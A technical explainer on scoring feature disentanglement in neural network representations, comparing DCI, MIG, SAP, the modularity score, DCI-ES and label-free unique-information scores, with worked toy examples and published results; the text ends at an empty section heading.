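# Measuring feature disentanglement in neural network representations: top-k scores, all-dimension scores and what they reward

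## What a disentanglement score is meant to measure

A neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a vector of numbers called a representation. The representation is disentangled when each number changes with one property of the input, such as colour, and stays the same when other properties change. People want disentangled representations because they are possible to interpret and allow one property to be edited at a time. A disentanglement score measures how close a network's representation is to this ideal.

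Researchers have proposed many such scores, which can rank the same networks differently. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets and compared seven scores. They traced the disagreements partly to different definitions of disentanglement and partly to how each score estimates the link between a property and a number.

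### Factors, codes and dimensions

In a simple example dataset, each image shows one shape that is red or blue and small or large, and all four combinations are equally common. Colour and size are the factors, the properties that vary across the data. The vector that the network produces for an image is its code, and each coordinate of the code is a dimension. If c is 0 for red and 1 for blue, and s is 0 for small and 1 for large, the obvious two-dimensional code is (c, s).

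That code is modular, because each dimension captures at most one factor, and compact, because only one dimension captures each factor. It is also informative about the factors, because anyone who knows the code can name both the colour and the size. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) calls modularity "disentanglement" and compactness "completeness". *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) replaces informativeness with "explicitness", which also requires that a simple rule, such as a linear one, can recover the factor from the code.

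A code can have any one of these properties and lack the other two:

| Code | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Modular | Compact | Informative about the factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | c | s | yes | yes | yes |
| Duplicate | c | c | yes | no | no |
| Merged | c + s | 0 | no | yes | no |
| Rotated | c + s | s − c | no | no | yes |

The duplicate code stores colour twice and drops size. In the merged code, one dimension holds the sum of colour and size, which is 0 for a small red shape, 2 for a large blue one and 1 for both a small blue one and a large red one, so the last two can't be distinguished. The rotated code loses nothing, since half the sum of its dimensions is the size and half their difference is the colour, but it looks the worst of the four because both factors affect both dimensions.

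### Entropy and mutual information

Many scores use information theory to measure how strongly a dimension "captures" a factor. The entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, give the standard formula:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0.

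Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose a friend looks at the fair coin and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits about the coin.

Conditional mutual information is what Y adds for someone who already knows Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

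If a second friend repeats the first one's report, this adds 0 bits. If the second friend looks independently and is also wrong one time in ten, the new report adds 0.21 bits, less than the 0.53 it would give alone, because the two reports mostly overlap. Conditioning can also raise the figure. If someone tosses a second fair coin and announces only whether the two coins match, the announcement alone gives no information about the first coin, but it gives one full bit to someone who has seen the second.

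For the shapes, dimension 1 of the ideal code has 1 bit of mutual information with colour and 0 with size. In the rotated code, each dimension has half a bit with each factor. A relation matrix is a table of these values, with a row for each dimension and a column for each factor. Modularity depends on whether each row has a single large entry, and compactness on whether each column does.

Informativeness can also refer to the input instead of the factors, and then no labels are necessary. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, define the informativeness of dimension zᵢ as I(x; zᵢ), where x is the whole input. To find what the dimension contributes on its own, they condition on the rest of the code:

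I(x; zᵢ | all other dimensions)

This is the dimension's unique information. In the duplicate code, each dimension has 1 bit about the image but no unique information, because the other dimension contains the same bit. In the ideal code, each has 1 bit, all of it unique. In the rotated code, each has 1.5 bits about the image, of which only 0.5 is unique. These amounts are easy to calculate because each dimension of the toy codes takes only two or three values. Continuous dimensions require binning or another estimation method, which introduces error.

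### Why the axes matter

The rotated code is the ideal code turned by 45 degrees and stretched by a factor of √2. In general, rotation means multiplying every code by an orthogonal matrix R. This preserves all lengths and inner products, and multiplying by the transpose of R reverses it, so the code as a whole carries as much information as before. A linear classifier that reads all the dimensions can do just as well once its weights are rotated in the same way. The individual dimensions can change, however, because a rotation can mix every factor into each of them.

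In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues illustrate this with an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. One encoder outputs (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V), with one dimension for each quantity. Another multiplies these four outputs by an invertible mixing matrix, which preserves all the information but makes every dimension depend on all four factors. The R² of a linear probe, which is the share of each factor's variance that a linear model can predict from the full code, is the same for both encoders. A score has to examine dimensions one at a time to detect the mixing. A network can therefore have a low modularity score without having lost any information about the factors. Eastwood and Williams similarly conclude that when the data fix the factors only up to a rotation, their informativeness score stays valid, but their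 other two scores depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

A learner also cannot find the right axes from unlabelled data alone. Locatello and colleagues prove that for any two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many invertible maps mix every variable into every output yet leave the distribution unchanged. A model with the mixed variables therefore generates exactly the same images as a model with the separate ones. The result applies to round Gaussians, which rotation leaves unchanged, and also to distributions that rotation would alter, such as the uniform. Any separation an unsupervised network achieves must come from biases built into the model and from how well those biases fit the data.

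### The models

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which turns an input into a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand term measures the quality of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed prior p, usually an independent normal distribution for each dimension. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a beta-VAE has β above 1. As Locatello and colleagues explain, the divergence averaged over the data equals I(x; z), the information the code carries about the input, plus the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. A larger β therefore pushes the dimensions towards independence but also reduces the information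 in the code. Ridgeway and Mozer found that raising β made the codes for images of video-game characters more modular but less explicit. FactorVAE leaves β at 1 and targets dependence between the dimensions directly by adding a penalty on total correlation, the divergence between the joint distribution of the dimensions and the product of their individual distributions.

Contrastive learning uses no decoder. It alters one image in two random ways, for example by cropping, and trains the encoder f to give the two versions, x and x⁺, codes with a large inner product and to give different images codes with a small one. The most common loss, InfoNCE, is the negative logarithm of the ratio of exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) to the sum of that term and the corresponding terms for the other images. The loss depends on the codes only through their inner products, so applying the same rotation to every code leaves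 it unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove this for any loss of this kind, and *CCAR* (2026) points out that it also holds for the variant with class labels. To address this, Wang and colleagues' method, NCL, forbids negative values in the code. Most rotations of a sparse non-negative code would produce some negative numbers, so the constraint ties the features to the axes. Their uniqueness proof requires each hidden class to have at least one image that belongs to no other class.

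A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations x of another network and rewrites them as a longer code z, whose dimensions researchers call latents:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' absolute values, which drives most latents to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents on activations of the language model GPT-4. The axes of such a sparse code can still vary between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

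### Sparse, silent and noisy dimensions

A code is sparse when most of its dimensions are zero for any one input. Different inputs can use different dimensions, so every dimension of a sparse code may still carry information. A silent dimension, called "dead" in the SAE literature, carries none because it is zero or nearly constant on all inputs. Wang and colleagues observed both sparsity and silent dimensions in NCL codes. About 90% of the dimensions were zero for a given image, and in one example 86 of 512 dimensions were inactive on every image.

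A noisy dimension varies almost independently of the input. VAEs are prone to this. The encoder can assign nearly the same normal distribution to every image in some dimension, so the sampled value varies between draws while I(x; zᵢ) stays near zero. Checking variance would detect a silent dimension but not a noisy one.

Whether a latent counts as silent depends on how long it is observed. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens (words or word pieces). By that standard, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their 16-million-latent model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, reports "dead" latents that do activate, but far too rarely for its observation window to register. A count of silent dimensions therefore means little without the threshold and number of inputs used to obtain it.

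Sparsity does not guarantee modularity either. If the four kinds of shape have the codes (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), three quarters of the values are zero for every image, every dimension is active for some images, and the code identifies the image exactly. But each dimension responds to a combination, such as small and red, and has 0.31 bits of mutual information with colour and the same with size. The same code would be perfect if the four combinations were the factors of interest.

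### Two meanings of "top-k"

In a TopK autoencoder, k is the number of latents that may be active for one input. Gao and colleagues compute all the latents, keep the k largest and set the rest to zero, which makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces a looser version that keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so an input can use more or fewer than k latents.

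A top-k score ranks all dimensions of the code by some criterion across the data set, keeps the k best and discards the others for every input. SEPIN@k, for instance, is the mean unique information of the k dimensions that have the most of it. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents and k = 32 active latents per input may use thousands of different latents over a data set, but a top-32 score would cover only 32 of them. Both meanings of k can occur in one paper. Gao and colleagues evaluate their TopK autoencoders on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and record the result of the single best latent for each task, which is a selection with k = 1 whatever k the autoencoder uses.

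The two selections coincide only when something has gone wrong. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses activations whose average is large compared with their variation from input to input. In the limiting case, the same k latents are active for every input. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, that leaves 99.2% of the latents dead.

### What the evaluator has to choose

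The choice of score depends on whether factor labels exist. With labels, the evaluator can fill in a relation matrix and apply a score such as DCI (Eastwood and Williams's framework) or the mutual information gap (MIG), which compares the two dimensions most informative about each factor. Few scores work without labels, and for that reason *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed only scores that require them.

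Labels can also make scores misleading. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit images, in which colour depends on the type of fruit. A dimension that follows the type then also carries information about colour, so the correlation in the data lowers modularity. Correlation can also raise a score. Joshi and colleagues show that the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each factor with one dimension, approaches 1 for a thoroughly mixed code as the correlation between factors grows. Do and Tran stress that labels cover only the factors somebody thought to list. If the shapes also varied in position and nobody had labelled it, a dimension that mixed colour with position would score as perfectly modular.

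The evaluator must also decide which property matters. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, note that scores centred on modularity tend to start from each dimension and scores centred on compactness from each factor, so one cannot replace the other. Compactness is contested, and Ridgeway and Mozer leave it out of their definition. They give the example of an object's angle, which needs two dimensions, such as (sin θ, cos θ), to keep 359° next to 0°. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), which defines disentanglement through symmetries, also allows several dimensions per factor. Eastwood and Williams keep a compactness score, though they concede that a single variable cannot capture a circular factor accurately. Compactness is still worth measuring for someone who wants a single variable to control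 each factor.

A disentanglement score must also settle which dimensions to count. Adding eight silent dimensions to the ideal code for the shapes lowers the mean unique information from 1 bit to 0.2 bits, although the code is just as good. The mean over the best two dimensions stays at 1 bit, as does a mean that weights each dimension by its informativeness. However, the code (c, 0) has lost size altogether, yet its best dimension has 1 bit of unique information, the same as the best dimension of the ideal code, and the weighted mean is 1 bit for both codes. The plain mean does distinguish them, at 0.5 bits against 1, as does the total information in the code, at 1 bit against 2.

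## Scoring every dimension against labelled factors

To compute any score that uses labels, the evaluator collects codes and labels, fills in the relation matrix, normalises its entries and combines them into one number. The four most widely used scores are DCI, MIG, the modularity score and SAP (separated attribute predictability). They carry out these steps differently, which determines whether a score responds to modularity or compactness and how much a nearly inactive dimension counts.

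### Filling in the relation matrix

The evaluator runs the network on labelled inputs and stores each code with the input's factor values. The inputs are usually synthetic, because a program that draws images from chosen factor values supplies exact labels. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot, independently varying its azimuth, elevation and amounts of red, green and blue. With a VAE, the evaluator must choose between the mean of each dimension's distribution and a value sampled from it. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports lower MIG for sampled values than for means, because sampling adds noise.

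The relation matrix R has L rows (dimensions) and K columns (factors). MIG and the modularity score fill it with mutual information, which can detect any kind of dependence. Julka and colleagues warn that, for continuous values, the mutual information estimate is sensitive to the choice of bins. SAP records how well a simple model predicts the factor from one dimension alone. DCI trains a model to predict the factor from the whole code and records each dimension's importance, meaning how much the model relies on it.

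Unlike the other two measures, importance depends on the rest of the code. In the duplicate code, both dimensions have the same mutual information with colour. But a lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of its weights, can put all its weight on one copy without increasing its error or penalty. The matrix may then show the other copy as irrelevant, which makes the code look compact.

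### DCI

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, the three numbers that Eastwood and Williams report. For disentanglement (modularity), they divide each row of the matrix by its sum, which gives the share of the dimension's importance that goes to each factor:

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

The score of dimension i is one minus the entropy of these shares:

dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

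Logarithms to base K keep the entropy between 0 and 1. A dimension that matters for a single factor gets dᵢ = 1, and one that matters equally for all of them gets 0. The overall disentanglement is a weighted mean, Σᵢ ρᵢdᵢ, in which each weight is the dimension's share of all the importance in the matrix:

ρᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ

Eastwood and Williams added the weights to allow for dead or irrelevant dimensions, whose ρᵢ is close to 0.

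Completeness (compactness) applies the same idea to the columns. With P̃ᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₗ Rₗⱼ, the score of factor j is

cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ P̃ᵢⱼ log_L P̃ᵢⱼ

and the overall score is the mean over the factors. The base of the logarithm is now L, the number of dimensions, so the length of the code affects the score.

Informativeness is the error that the trained models make when they predict the factors on new data, so in the original framework a lower value is better. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), an extension of the framework, subtracts the error from 1 so that higher is better. The score also depends on the type of model, because a linear regression can extract only information that the code stores in linear form, while a more flexible model may find more.

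### MIG and SAP

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap. For each factor vⱼ they find the dimension with the most mutual information, z₍₁₎, and the runner-up, z₍₂₎:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [I(z₍₁₎; vⱼ) − I(z₍₂₎; vⱼ)] / H(vⱼ)

Dividing by the factor's entropy puts a factor with two values and one with forty on the same scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues considered averaging the best dimension's mutual information alone, but preferred the gap because it narrows when a rotated code spreads each factor over several dimensions and when a code stores the same factor twice.

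SAP has the same form but scores how well each dimension predicts each factor. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) uses the R² of a linear regression if the factor is continuous and the result of a classifier if it is discrete. For each factor, it subtracts the second-best value from the best, then averages these differences over the factors. In the version that Locatello and colleagues use, the predictor is a linear support vector machine, a classifier that here amounts to setting thresholds on one dimension. They train it on 10,000 points and test it on 5,000.

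Both scores use only the two best dimensions for each factor, so they can't distinguish a factor stored in two dimensions from one stored in many, as Julka and colleagues note. If the two best dimensions tie, the gap is 0 however well each captures the factor. For example, if a code stores an evenly distributed angle as its sine and cosine, both have the same mutual information with the angle, so MIG gives that factor a score of 0.

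MIG also does not compare the entries in a row, so it can miss a complete failure of modularity. For example, a code for the shapes could have c + 2s as one dimension and 0 as the other. The first dimension is then 0 for small red, 1 for small blue, 2 for large red and 3 for large blue. It carries 1 bit about colour and 1 bit about size, and the other dimension carries none, so MIG is 1. DCI-style disentanglement computed from the same matrix is 0. A variant called MIG-sup takes the gap along each row to detect this, but Julka and colleagues object that it divides by the entropy of the dimension and so ignores lost information.

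### The modularity score

Ridgeway and Mozer compare each row with an ideal one that keeps the largest entry and replaces the rest with 0. If mᵢⱼ is the mutual information between dimension i and factor j, and θᵢ is the largest entry in row i, the deviation from the ideal is

δᵢ = Σ mᵢⱼ² / (θᵢ² (K − 1)), summed over every factor except the best one

The modularity score is the mean of 1 − δᵢ over the dimensions. Squaring reduces the penalty for small leaks, so with two factors, a second entry one tenth as large as the first lowers a dimension's score by only 1%. The mean is unweighted, so a dimension with almost no information counts as much as the most informative one. For a dimension with no information at all, the formula becomes 0/0, and the implementer has to choose a value.

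### A worked example

Suppose that colour and size each have two equally common values, and so an entropy of 1 bit. A code has three dimensions with the following mutual information, in bits:

| Dimension | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A mostly captures colour, B mostly captures size, and C mixes the two. For colour, the gap between the two best dimensions is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and for size it is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. MIG is the mean of these two gaps, 0.45.

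For the purity of the rows, mutual information can take the place of DCI's importances, a substitution that also underlies MED (Mutual Information based Entropy Disentanglement). Colour accounts for 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, of A's total. The entropy of the shares 0.947 and 0.053 is 0.30 bits, which makes A's purity 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.68 for B and 0 for C. The row totals are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80, so the weights are 0.365, 0.327 and 0.308, and the weighted purity is

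0.365 × 0.70 + 0.327 × 0.68 + 0.308 × 0 ≈ 0.48

The unweighted mean is 0.46.

Now add a dimension D with 0.01 bits about colour and none about size. It is almost useless, but what little it carries concerns one factor, so its purity is 1. The table shows the effect on each score, and also what happens if the new dimension is a second copy of C instead:

| Score | A, B, C | With D | With a copy of C |
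|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Weighted purity | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Unweighted purity | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Modularity score | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Completeness | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Adding D or the copy of C leaves MIG unchanged, because neither changes the two highest values in any column. That is reasonable for D but questionable for the copy of C, which gives the code another mixed dimension. Adding D doesn't affect weighted purity, but adding the copy lowers it. The two unweighted scores rise when D is added. A hundred more dimensions like D would bring them close to 1, although the code would still describe the shapes about as badly as before.

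Adding D also raises completeness, but for another reason. D adds almost nothing to the entropy of the columns, but the base of the logarithm goes from 3 to 4, so the same entropy is a smaller fraction of the maximum. Replacing D with seven exactly silent dimensions would raise completeness to 0.67. In Eastwood and Williams's experiments, several dead dimensions helped one model reach a high completeness score. Their comparison was still fair because every model had 10 dimensions, but completeness is hard to compare between codes of different lengths.

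Another option is to remove dimensions like D before averaging. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) leaves out inactive neurons and scores each remaining one by dividing the largest entry in its row by the row's sum. The average for A, B and C is 0.80, and it would be 0.85 with D included. The lowest possible score is 1/K rather than 0, so with two factors even C gets 0.50. The average also depends on how inactivity is defined. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) discards dimensions whose standard deviation is below 0.05, which does not remove noisy dimensions.

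### How the choice of regressor changes DCI

DCI uses a regressor to predict the factors from the code, and different regressors produce different matrices. Eastwood and Williams scored four models on the teapot images with both a lasso and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A dimension's importance is the absolute value of its weight in the lasso, or the share of all splits in the forest's trees that use it. The four models were principal components analysis (PCA), a VAE, a beta-VAE with β = 6, and InfoGAN, an image generator whose training rewards mutual information between some of its input variables and the image.

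| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Disentanglement scores are 0.16 to 0.24 higher with the random forest than with the lasso, and InfoGAN's lead over the beta-VAE shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01. InfoGAN has clearly the lowest prediction error with the lasso but ranks third with the forest, which suggests that the two VAEs store more information about the factors than InfoGAN does, but in a form that a linear model can't extract.

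*DCI-ES* reports larger reversals. Eastwood and colleagues scored codes for MPI3D, a set of about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven labelled factors, and used the raw pixels as one baseline code. With a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, the pixels got a disentanglement score of 0.22 and a beta-VAE got 0.46. With a random forest, the pixels got 0.84 and the beta-VAE got 0.39. Few people would call raw pixels more disentangled than the code of a network trained to disentangle. One likely cause is that there are thousands of pixels, so a forest can use different ones for different factors, and few pixels matter for more than one factor.

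Joshi and colleagues found a related effect in a controlled setting. They mixed five independent factors linearly across the dimensions of a code and varied the number of dimensions. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with 10, though the code was just as mixed. DCI did better than one-to-one scores when separate groups of dimensions each stored one factor jointly, as sine and cosine do for an angle. In that case, disentanglement stayed near 1 at every code length, while the mean correlation coefficient fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the groups grew.

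Given these results, a DCI value is hard to interpret without knowing the regressor, its settings and the length of the code. A difference of 0.1 between two papers may come entirely from these choices rather than from the networks.

### What DCI-ES adds

Eastwood and colleagues extended the framework because neither disentanglement nor informativeness measures how much work it takes to use a code. An image's pixels contain nearly all the information about its factors, but extracting it takes a powerful model. The factors are easy to extract from a linear mixture like the rotated code, even though it isn't modular.

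Their new score for this, explicitness, comes from training a series of regressors of increasing capacity, such as forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plotting the test error of each against its capacity. If the error is already at its lowest with the simplest regressor, explicitness is 1. Otherwise they measure the area between the curve and its lowest point and compute

E = 1 − area / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]

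Here κ is capacity, ℓ_base is the error of a trivial guess and ℓ_best is the lowest error possible. The denominator is the area for a code whose error falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best, so such a code scores 0. With MLPs, the linear mixture had a disentanglement of only 0.13 but an explicitness of 1.0. Its explicitness dropped to 0.72 with forests, which split on one dimension at a time, so how easy a code is to use depends on the kind of regressor.

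The other new score, size, is K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions. It is reported because longer codes can score higher on informativeness and explicitness. On MPI3D, autoencoders with 5 dimensions scored 0.75 for informativeness and 0.74 for explicitness, while those with 500 scored 1.0 and 0.93. The extension can also derive the relation matrix from any regressor by using SAGE, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's predictions.

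To test whether explicitness is useful, Eastwood and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders and correlated each score with performance on 14 new tasks built from the factors. When they used simple linear models for the tasks, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with performance, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. The tasks favour explicitness because they required simple models to predict functions of the same factors. Even so, explicitness is a better guide than modularity for choosing a code to train simple classifiers on, though editing one property at a time still requires modularity.

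### Codes that the scores misjudge

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, tested the scores with relation matrices and codes they constructed by hand. They checked whether a score is high for every code that has the property the score is meant to measure, and low for every code that lacks it.

For DCI, they proved that the answer to both questions is no. In their first counterexample there are 11 factors and 11 dimensions, and each dimension has an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. Each dimension clearly has one main factor, but its score is

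1 + 0.8 log₁₁ 0.8 + 10 × 0.02 log₁₁ 0.02 ≈ 0.60

The score is 0.60 because the entropy heavily penalises a thin, even spread. If the remaining 0.2 all went to one other factor, the score would rise to 0.79, even though the dimension would then have a substantial second meaning. Whether 0.60 is wrong depends on how one reads the matrix, since a fifth of the importance does go to other factors. But the comparison counts against DCI, because it gives the evenly spread dimension the lower score and most people would find that dimension easier to interpret.

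Other formulas score the same row very differently. The modularity score would give it more than 0.999, because it squares the small entries. Julka and colleagues' EDI score subtracts the root mean square of the other entries from the largest one, which gives 0.78.

The second counterexample has two factors and two dimensions. One dimension has an importance of 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second, and the other has 0.01 and 0.09. The code barely captures the second factor, but disentanglement is still 0.957 because the second dimension gets so little weight. The weighting that protects DCI from dimensions like D also lets a code lose a factor with almost no penalty. Eastwood and Williams never meant disentanglement to detect missing factors. Informativeness does that, which is a good reason to report both.

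SAP fails both tests because it uses linear regression. If two factors are uniform between −1 and 1 and each dimension is the 15th power of a different factor, each dimension determines its factor exactly and doesn't depend on the other. But a linear fit explains only 32% of the variance, so SAP is 0.32. SAP is too high for the code (v₁, v₁²⁵ + v₂²⁵, v₂), because a linear fit captures little of how the middle dimension depends on both factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues report a SAP of 0.98 for this code. The exact R² values give about 0.90, which is still far too high for a code that stores each factor in two dimensions.

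MIG passes both tests, but they check only compactness, the property that Sepliarskaia and colleagues say it measures. The code (c + 2s, 0) has a MIG of 1 but no modularity.

### Misalignment and information spread over several dimensions

Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, identify two more general failings, one of which is that most scores match each factor to its best dimension separately, so they can match two factors to the same dimension.

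In Mahon and colleagues' example, the images show squares and circles that are blue or yellow. The first dimension is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the rest, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. The second dimension is noise, and MIG is 0.19. If the second dimension improves until it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, Mahon and colleagues consider the code better, because colour and shape would be separated if the first dimension only lost its information about shape. But MIG falls to 0.13 and SAP falls from 0.25 to 0.15, because the second dimension now predicts shape almost as well as the first.

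They say that DCI falls too, but they average disentanglement and completeness, which move in opposite directions. With mutual information as the measure of importance, disentanglement rises from 0 to 0.24, as it should, and completeness falls from 1 to 0.52. The example is therefore a stronger argument against compactness scores, and against averaging the parts of DCI, than against DCI disentanglement.

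They instead match all factors at once, requiring a different dimension for each and choosing the assignment with the greatest total mutual information. The standard Kuhn–Munkres algorithm finds this assignment efficiently. The problem also appears in trained networks. For one VAE trained on 3dshapes, a set of synthetic images of coloured objects in a room, separate matching assigned size and colour to the same dimension, while joint matching gave each its own dimension.

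The other failing is that a matrix of pairwise mutual information misses information that no single dimension holds. If two dimensions record two independent coin tosses and the factor is whether the coins match, the matrix has a zero for each dimension, so no formula applied to it can find the link. DCI's regressor takes the whole code as input, so it might find the link, but not if it is linear.

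Mahon and colleagues propose two replacement scores. Single-neuron classification (SNC) sorts the values of the matched dimension into as many bins as the factor has values and uses the bins to predict the factor. If a is the accuracy and r the accuracy expected by chance, the score is

SNC = max(0, (a − r) / (1 − r))

In the example with squares and circles, it rises from 0.25 to 0.45 when the second dimension improves. Neuron knockout (NK) trains one MLP to predict the factor from the whole code and another to predict it from the code without the matched dimension. The score is the drop in accuracy. The drop is small if the other dimensions still encode the factor, even if only in combination. A code with no information about the factor also scores near 0, because both MLPs predict at chance.

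On 3dshapes, an MLP predicted the factors from a beta-VAE's whole code with 99.8% accuracy. SNC was only 19.9%, and removing the matched dimension lowered the MLP's accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Most of the information about each factor was therefore available elsewhere in the code. Mahon and colleagues point out that this redundancy is useful because a network that keeps each factor in one dimension loses the factor if that dimension fails.

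To compare the scores, they trained models on images that left out one combination of shape and size, then tested whether a classifier could recognise that combination from the codes. Across six models and three data sets, accuracy correlated at 0.85 with SNC, 0.72 with NK, 0.57 with MIG, 0.46 with DCI disentanglement and 0.31 with SAP. These correlations rest on only 18 points. Accuracy was almost always near chance on two of the data sets, so differences between data sets may explain part of the correlation. On 3dshapes alone, SNC was still highest at 0.85, but completeness reached 0.82 and MIG 0.80, and six models are too few to separate them. The claim that SNC predicts generalisation best is less convincing than the examples of what pairwise scores miss.

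### Scores in use in 2025 and 2026

Despite these criticisms, MIG and DCI are still the most used scores in the literature, according to Dapueto and colleagues, who report both along with OMES, a newer score that combines modularity and compactness. Their microscope images have no factor labels, so they compute the scores on a synthetic data set before and after adapting the network to the real images. This measures whether the synthetic factors stay separate, but gives little information about the factors in real cells.

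*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) uses DCI in a benchmark for video, audio and time series. It joins the codes for all time steps into one vector and lets a group of dimensions represent each factor. It renames DCI's three parts modularity, compactness and explicitness, which adds to existing confusion over terms. Its explicitness is DCI's informativeness, which differs from explicitness as defined by Ridgeway and Mozer and as defined in *DCI-ES*.

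Researchers who study identifiability, or when a network can provably recover the true factors, tend to use different scores. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis published at major venues between 2020 and 2025. The mean correlation coefficient appeared in 25 of them, R² in 9, DCI in 2 and MIG in none. Networks from the two fields often have no score in common, even when researchers claim that both separate the same factors.

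## Scoring dimensions when there are no labels

Most real data sets have no factor labels, so none of the scores in the previous section applies to them. Do and Tran's scores work without labels because they use each dimension's unique information about the input instead.

### Deriving unique information

Let z be the whole code, zᵢ dimension i, and z₋ᵢ the code without dimension i. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in the code into the part that the other dimensions carry and the part that dimension i adds:

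I(x; z) = I(x; z₋ᵢ) + I(x; zᵢ | z₋ᵢ)

Rearranging this gives the unique information of the dimension, written uᵢ here:

uᵢ = I(x; zᵢ | z₋ᵢ) = I(x; z) − I(x; z₋ᵢ)

The score can't be negative, and it is 0 for a silent dimension. Computing it requires two mutual information values and no labels. The contrastive loss InfoNCE is one way to estimate those values for networks whose probabilities have no convenient formula.

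Do and Tran also write the same quantity in another form:

uᵢ = I(x; zᵢ) − I(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ) + I(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ | x)

Here I(x; zᵢ) is the dimension's informativeness, and I(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ) is its overlap with the rest of the code. The last term adds back any overlap that remains when the input is fixed, since that overlap comes from shared noise rather than the input. An ordinary VAE samples each dimension independently given the input, so the last term is 0. The term can be positive for an autoregressive encoder, which samples each dimension based on the earlier ones.

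Dropping the last term gives a variant that requires the dimensions to be independent of each other outright:

vᵢ = I(x; zᵢ) − I(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ)

Unlike uᵢ, vᵢ can be negative. Suppose both dimensions of a code hold the result of the same coin toss, which is independent of the image. Then uᵢ = 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, but vᵢ = 0 − 1 = −1. For ordinary VAEs, uᵢ and vᵢ are equal.

### From single dimensions to a whole code

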